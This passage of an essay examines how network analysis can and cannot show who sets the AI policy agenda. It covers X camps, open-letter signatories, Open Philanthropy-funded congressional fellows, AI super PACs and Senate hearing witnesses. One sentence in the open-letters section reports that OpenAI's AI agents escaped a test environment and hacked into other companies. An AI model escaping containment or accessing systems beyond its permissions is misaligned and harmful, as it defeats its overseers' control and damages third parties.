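Brooks then collected about 400,000 posts from the top 740 or so accounts, taking up to 1,000 of the most recent from each and none from before March 2023. He had a language model summarise each person's views on AI and used the summaries to sort the accounts into five groups. One group's name refers to P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

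| Camp | Main view | Favoured approach |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | Systems as capable as people or more so will arrive within 5–10 years; the risks are catastrophic but manageable | Testing for dangerous abilities, outside audits, government safety institutes |
| High P(doom)ers | Building superintelligence kills everyone by default | An international moratorium, protests, monitoring of computer chips |
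| Frontier Capability Maximizers | Scaling up leads to general AI, and responsible developers should get there first | Huge data centres, fast release of products |
| Open Source Democratizers | A few closed companies with all the power are the main danger | Freely available models, regulation of uses instead of the technology |
| Paradigm Skeptics | Language models won't lead to general AI, and present harms deserve more attention | Stricter evaluation, accountability for algorithms, other kinds of AI |

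The table is a useful introduction to the debate, and it includes positions that a map of safety and ethics papers would miss. But some of the camps combine opinions that don't have to go together. A roboticist may think language models will never be intelligent because they have no bodies, but have no interest in biased hiring software. A fairness researcher may expect general AI within five years and still consider bias more urgent. Both fit best among the Paradigm Skeptics, so AI ethics has no camp of its own. This might reflect the debate on X, or it might result from the seeds or the way the language model summarised people.

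Somebody can also belong in two camps, for instance by favouring open models today and a moratorium on superintelligence. An analyst could test how real the groups are by running the summaries and the sorting several times and counting how many people change camp. The analyst could also ask some of the 740 people which description fits them. The post also doesn't report how many accounts are in each camp, so the table doesn't show which view is most common among high-ranking accounts.

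The limit of 1,000 posts also means that the posts cover different lengths of time for different people. Someone who posts 50 times a day reaches the limit in under three weeks, while the median account had only 479 posts, which could go back to March 2023. The model may therefore have summarised one person's reaction to a single month's news and another's opinions over more than two years, including some they had since abandoned.

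### Whether the camps follow one another

Like Kirchner and colleagues' clusters, the five camps are based on what people wrote. They don't show whether members of a camp mostly follow each other, so they are not evidence of homophily. For example, a critic of AI safety might follow every prominent safety researcher to argue with them.

Brooks's data could answer the question, however. An analyst would go through every follow in the network and record the camp of the follower and the camp of the person they follow. Suppose, to keep it simple, that there were only two camps and 1,000 follows:

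| Follower | Follows establishment accounts | Follows sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Establishment | 600 | 50 |
| Sceptic | 150 | 200 |

Homophily is 80%, because 800 of the 1,000 follows stay within a camp. The correction for chance is slightly different from the one for co-authors, because following has a direction. The share of follows that random mixing would keep within camps is

$$Q=\sum_i a_i b_i$$

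where $a_i$ is the share of all follows that camp $i$ sends and $b_i$ is the share it receives. The establishment sends 65% and receives 75%, and the sceptics send 35% and receive 25%. This gives $Q$ = 0.575 and an assortativity of (0.8 − 0.575)/(1 − 0.575), or about 0.53.

For agenda-setting, the imbalance between the camps is more interesting than the total. In this example, 43% of sceptics' follows go to the establishment, while only 8% of the establishment's follows go to sceptics. Part of this gap arises because establishment accounts receive more follows overall. But an imbalance remains after accounting for that, with sceptics following the establishment at 57% of the rate expected under random mixing and the establishment following sceptics at only 31%. A pattern like this would suggest that sceptics keep up with the establishment's questions while few people in the establishment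 keep up with theirs, but it wouldn't prove it, since a follow doesn't show that anyone read a post or passed it on.

The labels would suit this purpose better than those in *Mind the Gap!*, where coauthoring a paper could change both authors' categories. Following someone doesn't change what either person has written. People who follow each other may come to write alike over time, but that would be a real social effect, not a mistake in the method.

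The sample is a bigger worry, because it may make the camps look closer in the calculation than they are. Brooks found people by going from one account to those it follows, which left out any ethics researcher whom nobody already in the network followed. The ethics researchers who were included may be the ones with the most followers in AI safety.

### Links and other sites

Brooks also counted links to websites in posts from X and material from the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and the newsletter platform Substack. Among sites about AI, OpenAI's came first, followed by Hugging Face (which hosts open models), Anthropic, the blog of the programmer Simon Willison, and the Alignment Forum.

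Links are in some ways better evidence than follows, because a person has to decide to share a particular page. The website of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, ranks ninth. The site exists for a single document, so its rank is decent evidence that people discussed the scenario, including any who linked to it to disagree.

The rest of the list is harder to interpret. OpenAI appears three times and the blogger Scott Alexander twice, because each uses more than one web address. An author could also push their own site up the list by linking to it often, so counting the people who link to each site would be fairer than counting links. No organisation that specialises in AI ethics is in the top 30, but this is weak evidence about the field's influence in the wider debate, because two of the four sources are forums where people interested in AI safety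 gather.

Dupuis looked outside this circle, at Bluesky and Truth Social, which have attracted people who left Twitter for political reasons. He used Bluesky to represent the political left and Truth Social to represent the right, and had a language model extract about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts per site. Bluesky users mostly dismissed AI as hype and ridiculed concerns about AI safety. He found some good-faith references on Truth Social to the *AI 2027* team and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, but only hostility toward these people on Bluesky.

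So these safety advocates have reached people well beyond their own network on X. But mockery is weaker evidence of agenda-setting than a serious rebuttal, because someone who jokes about a question may not think it worth answering.

Dupuis warned against drawing firm conclusions after a reader pointed out that the post gave 64% of Bluesky claims as "very negative", while its graph seemed to show 64% as "somewhat negative". He replied that the work was "fairly low-effort and exploratory" and aimed to get quick insights from a lot of AI automation, though he was much more confident that Bluesky had very little positive content about AI. His reply concerned the comparison of the two sites, but Brooks used the same kind of automation to judge which X accounts were relevant and which camp each person belonged to.

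## Open letters and the argument over pausing AI

People rarely revisit whom they follow on X, but replies and signatures are dated, so analysts can link them to particular arguments. One of the biggest arguments began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the letter gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. The companies didn't pause, but many people started arguing about whether they should.

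### Turning replies into ties

For *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, Jess and Bayhan (2024) collected posts from 15 March to 12 April 2023, two weeks on either side of the day the main news media reported the letter. Their network has a tie from user A to user B if A replied to B, retweeted B or mentioned B's username. They left out quote posts, which are reposts with an added comment, because the comment often changes the meaning of the original.

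Each tie starts on the day of the post and ends four days later, or sooner if the same two people interact again and a new tie replaces it. Jess and Bayhan also call this a five-day period, apparently counting both the first and last days. A reply happens in a moment, so they had to give it a duration to draw a network that changes over time. When they tried shorter periods, the network changed too fast to be informative.

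Keeping each tie active for four days is reasonable for drawing the network, but it can inflate a measure of influence. Jess and Bayhan measured a person's reach by counting everyone connected to that person through a chain of ties over time. Suppose C replies to B on Monday, and B retweets A on Wednesday. C's reply can't have been a response to anything B got from A. But Monday's tie is still active on Wednesday, so the software can link A to C through B and count C towards A's reach.

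Search terms can also make someone look central. For busy topics, Jess and Bayhan recommend searching in two stages. An analyst first uses narrow terms, such as "Elon Musk AI letter", to find people who posted about a specific topic, then collects their posts on a wider subject, such as ChatGPT. This keeps the data manageable, but Musk would then look central partly because the analyst had selected people who talk about him.

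None of the six searches that Jess and Bayhan list for their case study includes a person's name. They combine "ChatGPT" or "OpenAI" with "generative", "LLM" or "large language models". OpenAI's position therefore comes partly from a search for its name, unlike Musk's. One of the paper's example posts contains "OpenAI" only in the username @OpenAI, so the search seems to match usernames too. Every post found that way adds a tie to OpenAI's account. Sam Altman may also gain ties if people who tag the company often tag its chief executive.

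The search terms don't include any reference to the letter either. They would miss someone who wrote "I've just signed the pause letter", but include someone advertising a course on generative AI with ChatGPT. The study therefore covers how people interested in language models talked during the month of the letter, and only partly the argument over pausing.

### Musk and Altman

The network diagrams show 1,323 accounts, each with at least ten ties. Musk reached 799 people and Altman 708. Almost everyone Altman reached was already within Musk's reach, which Jess and Bayhan interpret to mean that Musk's influence spread a few days sooner.

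Ranking by number of interactions puts Altman first instead. His count jumped from 8 to 213 near the end of the month, while Musk's peaked at 19. A single popular post that tagged Altman could explain the jump, if each retweet added another tie.

Neither result shows who led the debate about the letter. Musk had signed it but didn't post about it directly. Altman's reach grew mostly between 22 and 25 March, before the main media reported the letter on 28 March, and Jess and Bayhan conclude that the growth seems unrelated to it. They also calculated reach only for these two men, so it is unclear whether either figure is unusual. Hundreds of other accounts might also have been able to reach 700 people within a month.

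Ties don't distinguish support from attack, so "Thank you for signing this" and "You only signed this so that your own company could catch up" count as the same kind of tie when sent as replies to Musk. Hostile replies, like critical citations, can still be evidence of agenda-setting if they discuss whether to pause AI. But many people mention Musk to complain about something else, or just to get his attention.

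Jess and Bayhan scored the emotional tone of each post from -1 to 1, but tone doesn't reliably show whom a writer opposes. One of their example posts tags OpenAI and is about Italy's ban on ChatGPT. One program scored it -0.681 and another 0.047, but neither score shows whether the writer was annoyed with OpenAI or with the Italian authorities.

Their word counts are better evidence of agenda-setting. Posts containing "risk", "danger" or "harm" rose sharply on 28 March and returned to their earlier level the next day, while the average tone hardly changed all month. So the letter probably led this group to talk more about danger for a day, without making their posts noticeably more negative. Jess and Bayhan link much of the increase to retweets of a few influential accounts, though they later describe the use of these words as spread across the network. Identifying those accounts would have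 revealed more about who set the agenda than comparing Musk with Altman.

### Ties between people who sign the same letter

A list of signatories is a two-mode network, because it ties people to letters and not to each other. Suppose there are three letters and five signatories:

| Person | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | signed | signed | |
| B | signed | signed | |
| C | signed | | |
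| D | | signed | signed |
| E | | | signed |

To get ties between people, the analyst counts the letters that each pair both signed:

$$w_{ij}=\sum_l b_{il}\,b_{jl}$$

Here $b_{il}$ is 1 if person $i$ signed letter $l$ and 0 otherwise. A and B have a tie of 2. A–C, B–C, A–D, B–D and D–E each have a tie of 1, and the other pairs have none. D has the highest betweenness, 3 compared with 1 each for A and B, because every path to E runs through D. But D looks like a broker only because D signed two letters with different supporters, and D may never have met any of the others.

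The problem gets worse with longer lists. A letter with $n$ names produces $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so a thousand names produce 499,500 and the 50,000 signatures on the pause letter would produce about 1.25 billion. Newman's weighting for co-authors would stop the longest letter from dominating the network, but co-signing would still be weaker evidence of a relationship than co-authorship, because co-authors have at least worked on the same paper and signatories may only have filled in the same web form.

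The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, by employees of leading AI companies, shows how misleading these ties can be. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the list on launch day, when it had 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. If an analyst tied every signatory to every other, about 66% of the ties would cross between companies. That share follows from the group sizes alone, so it isn't evidence that rival firms are working together closely. Assortativity by company is almost exactly zero for the same reason, and would be even if no one at Anthropic had ever spoken to anyone at OpenAI.

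No one seems to have published a network analysis of the signatories of the main AI letters. A useful one would probably focus on the overlap between letters and ignore pairs of people who only signed the same letter. Suppose 10,000 people could have signed either of two letters, 500 signed the first, and 1,000 signed the second. If the two decisions were unrelated, about 50 people would have signed both (500 × 1,000 / 10,000). An overlap of 200 would be good evidence that the two letters appeal to the same circle.

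This calculation requires knowing who could have signed. *Pacing the Frontier* was for employees of frontier AI companies, so the absence of an independent academic doesn't suggest disagreement. The organisers of a 2023 statement on extinction published only names that met a certain bar, to give it more authority. Matching people across letters is also difficult, because 267 of the 1,134 launch-day signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were anonymous and at least one OpenAI employee appears under a pseudonym, roon. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes roon as saying that he signed with his real name but the organisers preferred the pseudonym.

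### What the signatories of the pause letter wanted

Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students writing for a course, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received contributions from 37 people and spoke to 21.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of getting a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

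Many signatories wanted to draw attention to the risks of AI. Some hoped regulators would act, and others hoped the public would start to understand the technology better. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy if the letter drew attention to the risks, even without a pause. These signatories were willing to support a proposal they doubted in order to set an agenda.

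The signatories disagreed about what should be on the agenda. James Koppel, a software researcher, worried most about human extinction. Vardi thought society should deal with present dangers, such as polarisation and automated fraud. Others worried about lost jobs, people getting attached to chatbots, or a few companies becoming too powerful. In a network built from shared signatures, Koppel and Vardi would have the same tie as two people who agreed about everything.

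The interviews are only weak evidence about the 50,000 signatories. About a quarter of the people contacted responded, all of them early signatories, and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed. It also leaves out experts who declined to sign, whose reasons would help show how much support the letter lost because of its wording. But even this small sample shows that signing can mean very different things to different people.

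### Four letters and their organisers

| Letter | Organisers | Request | Prominent signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments (March 2023) | Future of Life Institute | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Max Tegmark |
| Statement on AI Risk (May 2023) | Center for AI Safety | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton |
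| Statement on superintelligence (October 2025) | Future of Life Institute | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, politicians from left and right |
| Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it | US support for international tools to control the pace of automated AI development | John Schulman, Jakub Pachocki, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei |

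FLI drafted the pause letter and spent weeks approaching hundreds of researchers and people in industry before publishing it. Tens of thousands of others then added their names.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, took a different approach with a single sentence, the *Statement on AI Risk*. One of its stated purposes is to create common knowledge, which here means letting experts who worry about severe risks know how many others do too. Time reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. According to Fortune (2023), many of the leading names had not signed the pause letter, and Altman had criticised it for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. The new statement did not call for a pause, so he could sign it without agreeing to one.

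This made the statement easier to sign but harder to interpret. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy, since a warning that a product might end humanity also suggests that it is extremely powerful. An executive could sign for marketing purposes, out of real concern, or for both reasons, and the list of signatories doesn't show which.

The 2025 statement also drew signatories from outside the AI field. A Center for AI Safety newsletter called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. *Pacing the Frontier*, by contrast, accepted signatures only from people inside the companies. Its website (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) lists Schulman, Pachocki and other senior people first, so the names aren't in the order they signed.

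The statement had 1,134 names on its first day and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). About 86% of the August signatories had therefore signed by the end of the first day. The organisers had probably recruited most of them in private beforehand, as FLI did with its first few hundred. Much of the persuasion may have happened before any public record existed, which makes it much harder for an analyst to work out who persuaded whom. Sign-up times and a record of who invited each person would help, but organisers rarely have a reason to publish them.

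The number of names also depends on where the organisers looked for signatories. According to a count that thezvi quotes, which uses LinkedIn figures for company size, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's higher share might reflect its culture, or more people there might have been invited to sign. Either way, it doesn't show that Anthropic's employees chose the question.

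### Who chooses the question

The organisers of these letters have the best claim to have set their agenda, because they choose the question and everyone else can only sign the finished text or decline. FLI raised the question of a pause, and people argued about pausing even though many signatories didn't expect or particularly want one.

Prospective signatories can influence a letter's text while the organisers are writing it. thezvi praises *Pacing the Frontier* for asking only for preparations, avoiding words like "pause" and not spelling out the threat to human survival, all of which let more people sign. Nate Soares of MIRI thought it was too soft and objected that a phrase about realising AI's potential treats the technology as a good thing that just needs some care. If a chief scientist had agreed to sign only without the word "pause", that person would have changed what thousands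 of people read but would still appear in the list as one signature, the same as a junior engineer.

Famous signatories mainly help a letter get noticed. Baeza-Yates told Struckman and Kupiec that the main names on the pause letter gave it the potential for public impact, so fame probably helped attract other signatories as well as journalists. To separate the effect of the names from that of the text, researchers could show people the same letter with different signatories, then ask a week later which problems they considered most important. The effect of the names is harder to isolate in real letters, because those with well-known signatories usually have well-connected organisers too.

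A person's place on the list is a poor guide to their later influence. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation thread made news in September 2026, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July as one of hundreds of Anthropic employees, far below the famous names. Altman wasn't among the OpenAI leaders whom thezvi listed as signatories. But OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, and Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. A network built from the signatures would include Coxon and might omit Altman.

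Journalists can also change the question under debate after a letter is published. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help develop tools for controlling the pace of AI, in case the world needs them. A CNN wire report on ABC11's website, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described this as urging the government to slow AI development. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, as saying they didn't want a pause. Someone who read only the CNN report might have argued about whether to slow down now, a question the organisers had carefully avoided.

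Some of the attention would have come without any letter. On 21 July, a week before the launch, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. The US congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter on 4 August in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He mentioned the breaches first and used them to argue for mandatory rules, which the letter doesn't request. His statement is evidence that the letter reached Congress, but he might have called for the same rules without it.

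Some critics think the organisers were following a larger plan. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student publication *The Stanford Review*, alleges that people affiliated with effective altruism deliberately built public support for a government-mandated slowdown through political committees, philanthropies, research groups and campaigners. Shared funders or staff wouldn't prove this, because people who independently worry about AI may well work for the same organisations and apply to the same donors. Stronger evidence would be messages or grant conditions, written before the campaigns, that specified what the groups should ask for.

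## Funders, advisers and witnesses in Washington

A grant that pays for someone to work in a senator's office can reach Congress more directly than an open letter. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico tied them to a network that was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. Critics feared that this focus would divert Congress from rules that would restrict tech companies sooner, in effect accusing the funder of setting Congress's agenda.

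### From a funder to a Senate office

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists the offices that Politico named as having fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, with AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans for licensing AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. This is legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay such fellows' salaries.

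The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit whose fellowship Open Philanthropy incubated, links the money to the offices. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training in policymaking, then talk with possible hosts until both sides find a match, and Horizon funds them to work with the host for a year or two. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. The programme is still running, and a listing at Rutgers gives the pay as $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year.

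Later funding is harder to trace. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife run both Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Counting them as separate funders would therefore make Horizon look more independent than it is. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which uses tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust in 2024. The trust manages giving accounts for other people, so the filing doesn't show whose money it was.

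Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told the Chronicle that he had run the project independently from the beginning. He said that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. Horizon later told the Examiner that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. A source close to the institute added that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, still sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies that matter to their funder.

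A donor who never gives an instruction can still influence an agenda by paying for AI specialists instead of, say, housing specialists. An office with an AI specialist will probably do more work on AI. But a senator who already cares about AI has more reason to want such a fellow, and Horizon's matching process makes that pairing likely. Comparing offices that hosted a fellow with offices that wanted one but didn't find a match would help separate the fellow's effect from the office's existing interest in AI.

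The Examiner's main example has the same difficulty. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Banks's office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Even if the fellow drafted all of it, the idea might have been Banks's. The chain from funder to office doesn't show whose idea it was, though dated drafts or emails could.

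Suppose an analyst draws the chain as a network, with Horizon tied to Open Philanthropy and to the offices of Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal. Horizon's betweenness is 10, because the path between every other pair runs through it. All the others score zero, including Open Philanthropy, which is supposed to be steering the offices. Six of the ten paths connect two senators' offices, which have little need of a fellowship to reach each other.

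The chain does show that fellows had access to these offices and that the offices shared a source of funding. Shared funding is poor evidence of agreement, though. Horizon's early supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the investor Joe Lonsdale also gave money to Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict AI regulation. If the fund belongs to his family, as its name suggests, a map of shared donors would connect Horizon to one of the AI safety movement's main opponents. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and OpenAI's president is now one of Leading the Future's biggest donors.

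Access also brings more influence in some offices than in others. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) describes TechCongress, a similar programme that has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices. One of them, Victoria Houed, arrived thinking that the people loudest on social media had the power. She found that leadership posts, committee seats and seniority mattered more, even more than good ideas. The Examiner counts nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which helps judge whether the programme favours a party. But a fellow with one of Schumer's three senators in 2023 was probably much better placed to influence AI law than a fellow with a new member of the House.

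### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies reach legislators through the more familiar route of lobbying. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 26 times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation. Only part of that money concerned AI, because the totals also cover subjects such as tax and privacy. Federal lobbying reports list the issues and the chambers or agencies that lobbyists contacted, but not the individual legislators, so an analyst can connect Microsoft to the Senate but not to Heinrich's office. The offices where fellows work, by contrast, are public, but much of their work isn't.

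In the 2026 midterm elections, both sides of the AI regulation debate also used super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light federal rules. Public First followed a few months later to oppose it. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

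| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Greg Brockman (president of OpenAI), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Dario Amodei (chief executive of Anthropic) |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Race of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

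HR NEWS reports that Leading the Future's main committee told the Federal Election Commission (FEC) it had raised $50.3 million directly. The network claimed $125 million for the second half of 2025, a figure that covers more than the main committee. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

On the other side, Amodei gave Public First $1 million. According to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that it didn't use the money for election activity. A chain from Anthropic through the non-profit to Public First's adverts would therefore show the money going to a use Anthropic had prohibited. The condition doesn't rule out an indirect effect, because the gift may free up the non-profit's other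 money for election activity. But terms like these are much better evidence of what a funder wanted than the payment alone.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published by The Intercept, used FEC records to track the networks' election spending, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the results. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI law. (NDTV Profit's figures for Bores total $23 million, so the two counts probably include different spending.) Weighting ties by money would make Bores the hub of the whole network, yet he lost his primary in June, and over a third of the money was spent against him.

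Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He has an interest in saying so, but he may be right. If he is, Leading the Future helped to defeat a candidate but also drew attention to the kind of law it opposes.

The network may have wanted to keep AI rules off the agenda. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, says the network tried to intimidate legislators into avoiding the subject. If a legislator dropped a bill to avoid ending up like Bores, the network would have influenced the agenda, but no spending record would show it. One could look for this effect by checking whether the number of AI bills introduced by legislators in competitive seats fell after August 2025, relative to the number introduced by those in safe seats.

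Election results are no better as a measure. Leading the Future has ties to about four times as many winners as Public First, but it backed many candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. Public First's ten winners include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who designed two of the most sweeping state AI laws. Two members who regularly raise AI regulation could do more to set the agenda than a much larger group who rarely mention it.

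Voters also had reasons to worry about AI that did not depend on either network's spending, such as data centres that raise their electricity bills. NDTV Profit links their growing concern to a backlash against data centres and a series of cyberattacks that used AI. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

### Who testified to the Senate

Committee leaders have more direct control over what Congress discusses, and they protect it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that after the Democrats won both chambers that month, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. Committee leaders also choose the topic and witnesses for a hearing, so testifying shows that a witness had access, but also that someone else chose the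 topic.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. They included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and Nvidia's chief scientist William Dally. Others were academics such as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, executives from the news industry, New Hampshire's secretary of state and former employees of AI companies.

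Leach says that witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen. But the appendix lists all 21 witnesses and labels only eight as purely tech industry. Another three have that label alongside academia or ethics research, and two used to work in the industry. The share is 38%, 52% or 62%, depending on which of these groups count. Some of the borderline cases are critics, such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. As in *Mind the Gap!*, the people who are hardest to classify have a large effect on the result.

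The labels also leave out funding. Helen Toner, labelled an academic and former industry insider, testified while at CSET, the Georgetown centre whose research clusters she and Acharya had studied. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder.

Leach grouped statements from the hearings by theme and found three recurring assumptions:

- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Altman spoke of tools that might one day help to cure cancer, and Russell estimated that general AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.
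- **AI is inevitable.** Dally said that the AI genie was already out of the bottle.
- **AI should serve American values and keep the US ahead.** Rijul Gupta, who runs a company called Deep Media, warned senators against adopting China's approach to regulation.

Leach concludes that these assumptions replaced evidence. In her view, they let the industry influence what senators thought was possible, while present harms such as discrimination and energy use got too little attention.

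One of her examples supports this well. At the first hearing, Altman said that current systems couldn't yet cure cancer or solve climate change. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's caveat.

The genie metaphor is a worse example. Leach quotes Dally and then Senator Cory Booker using it, as if Booker had picked it up from the industry, but Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Booker could have heard it from someone else in the industry, or both men could have been using a cliché. Leach also doesn't count how often each theme came up or how often witnesses challenged it, so the quotations show that the ideas came up, but not how dominant they were.

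Blumenthal's case shows how hard it is to trace influence over a single senator. He told the second hearing that he didn't expect the pause in AI development that some experts wanted. Leach attributes this to the belief that AI is inevitable. His remark is also evidence that the campaign for a pause had reached the Senate's agenda without persuading the chair. Blumenthal also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, which fits Politico's account of a network promoting long-term risks. The Open Philanthropy-funded fellow in his office, the tech executives at his hearings and the news could all have influenced him, and drawing a tie for each wouldn't show how much any of them mattered.

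### Tying witnesses to claims

Discourse network analysis records what people say instead of who pays or meets them. A coder goes through testimony or news reports and notes the speaker, the claim, the date and whether the speaker supports or rejects the claim. The result is a two-mode network of people and claims, from which the analyst derives ties between people who take the same positions. For example, suppose three witnesses respond to four claims:

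| Claim | Executive | Professor | Former employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will bring great benefits | supports | supports | supports |
| Nobody can stop its development | supports | rejects | rejects |
| Strict rules would help China | supports | supports | rejects |
| Powerful models should need a licence | rejects | supports | supports |

A simple score for two witnesses is the number of claims on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree:

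$$n_{ij}=\sum_c s_{ic}\,s_{jc}$$

Here $s_{ic}$ is 1 if witness $i$ supports claim $c$, −1 if they reject it, and 0 if they don't mention it. The score is 2 for the professor and the former employee, 0 for the executive and the professor, and −2 for the executive and the former employee. If the analyst keeps only positive scores, the professor and the former employee form a coalition and the executive is alone.

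Everyone supports the first claim, so it adds one to every pair's score without distinguishing between witnesses. Leach's theme of great benefits would probably have the same effect, since she found the belief among academics and senators as well as executives. The scores also depend on how finely the coder divides the claims. If the coder splits the last claim into three, about licences, audits and a new agency, and the witnesses take the same sides on each, the score for the executive and the professor falls from 0 to −2 even though their testimony is the same.

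Coders must also distinguish what people want from what they expect. Russell signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause would happen. If the claim is "AI companies should pause", Russell supports it and Blumenthal took no clear position in that remark. If the coder writes only "pause", Russell and Blumenthal appear to disagree. A witness whom senators ask about only one subject will also have few ties, whatever they think about the others.

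The method is good at finding coalitions, but members of the same coalition may not have influenced one another. The dates are more useful than the scores for identifying agenda-setters, because they show who first raised a claim in the material. They would have shown that Booker spoke before Dally.

Researchers can also simulate coalitions. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models predict the effects of government policies. In part of the test, models play interested parties, based on public records of what the real parties did. Over several rounds, each model chooses which of the others to persuade or join and proposes terms, and the test compares the resulting coalitions with recorded commitments. This might help an analyst guess who would unite against a new chip export rule. But the simulated ties are predictions, and the models form them partly because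 the exercise asks them to look for allies, so these ties shouldn't go on a map of observed relations between real organisations.

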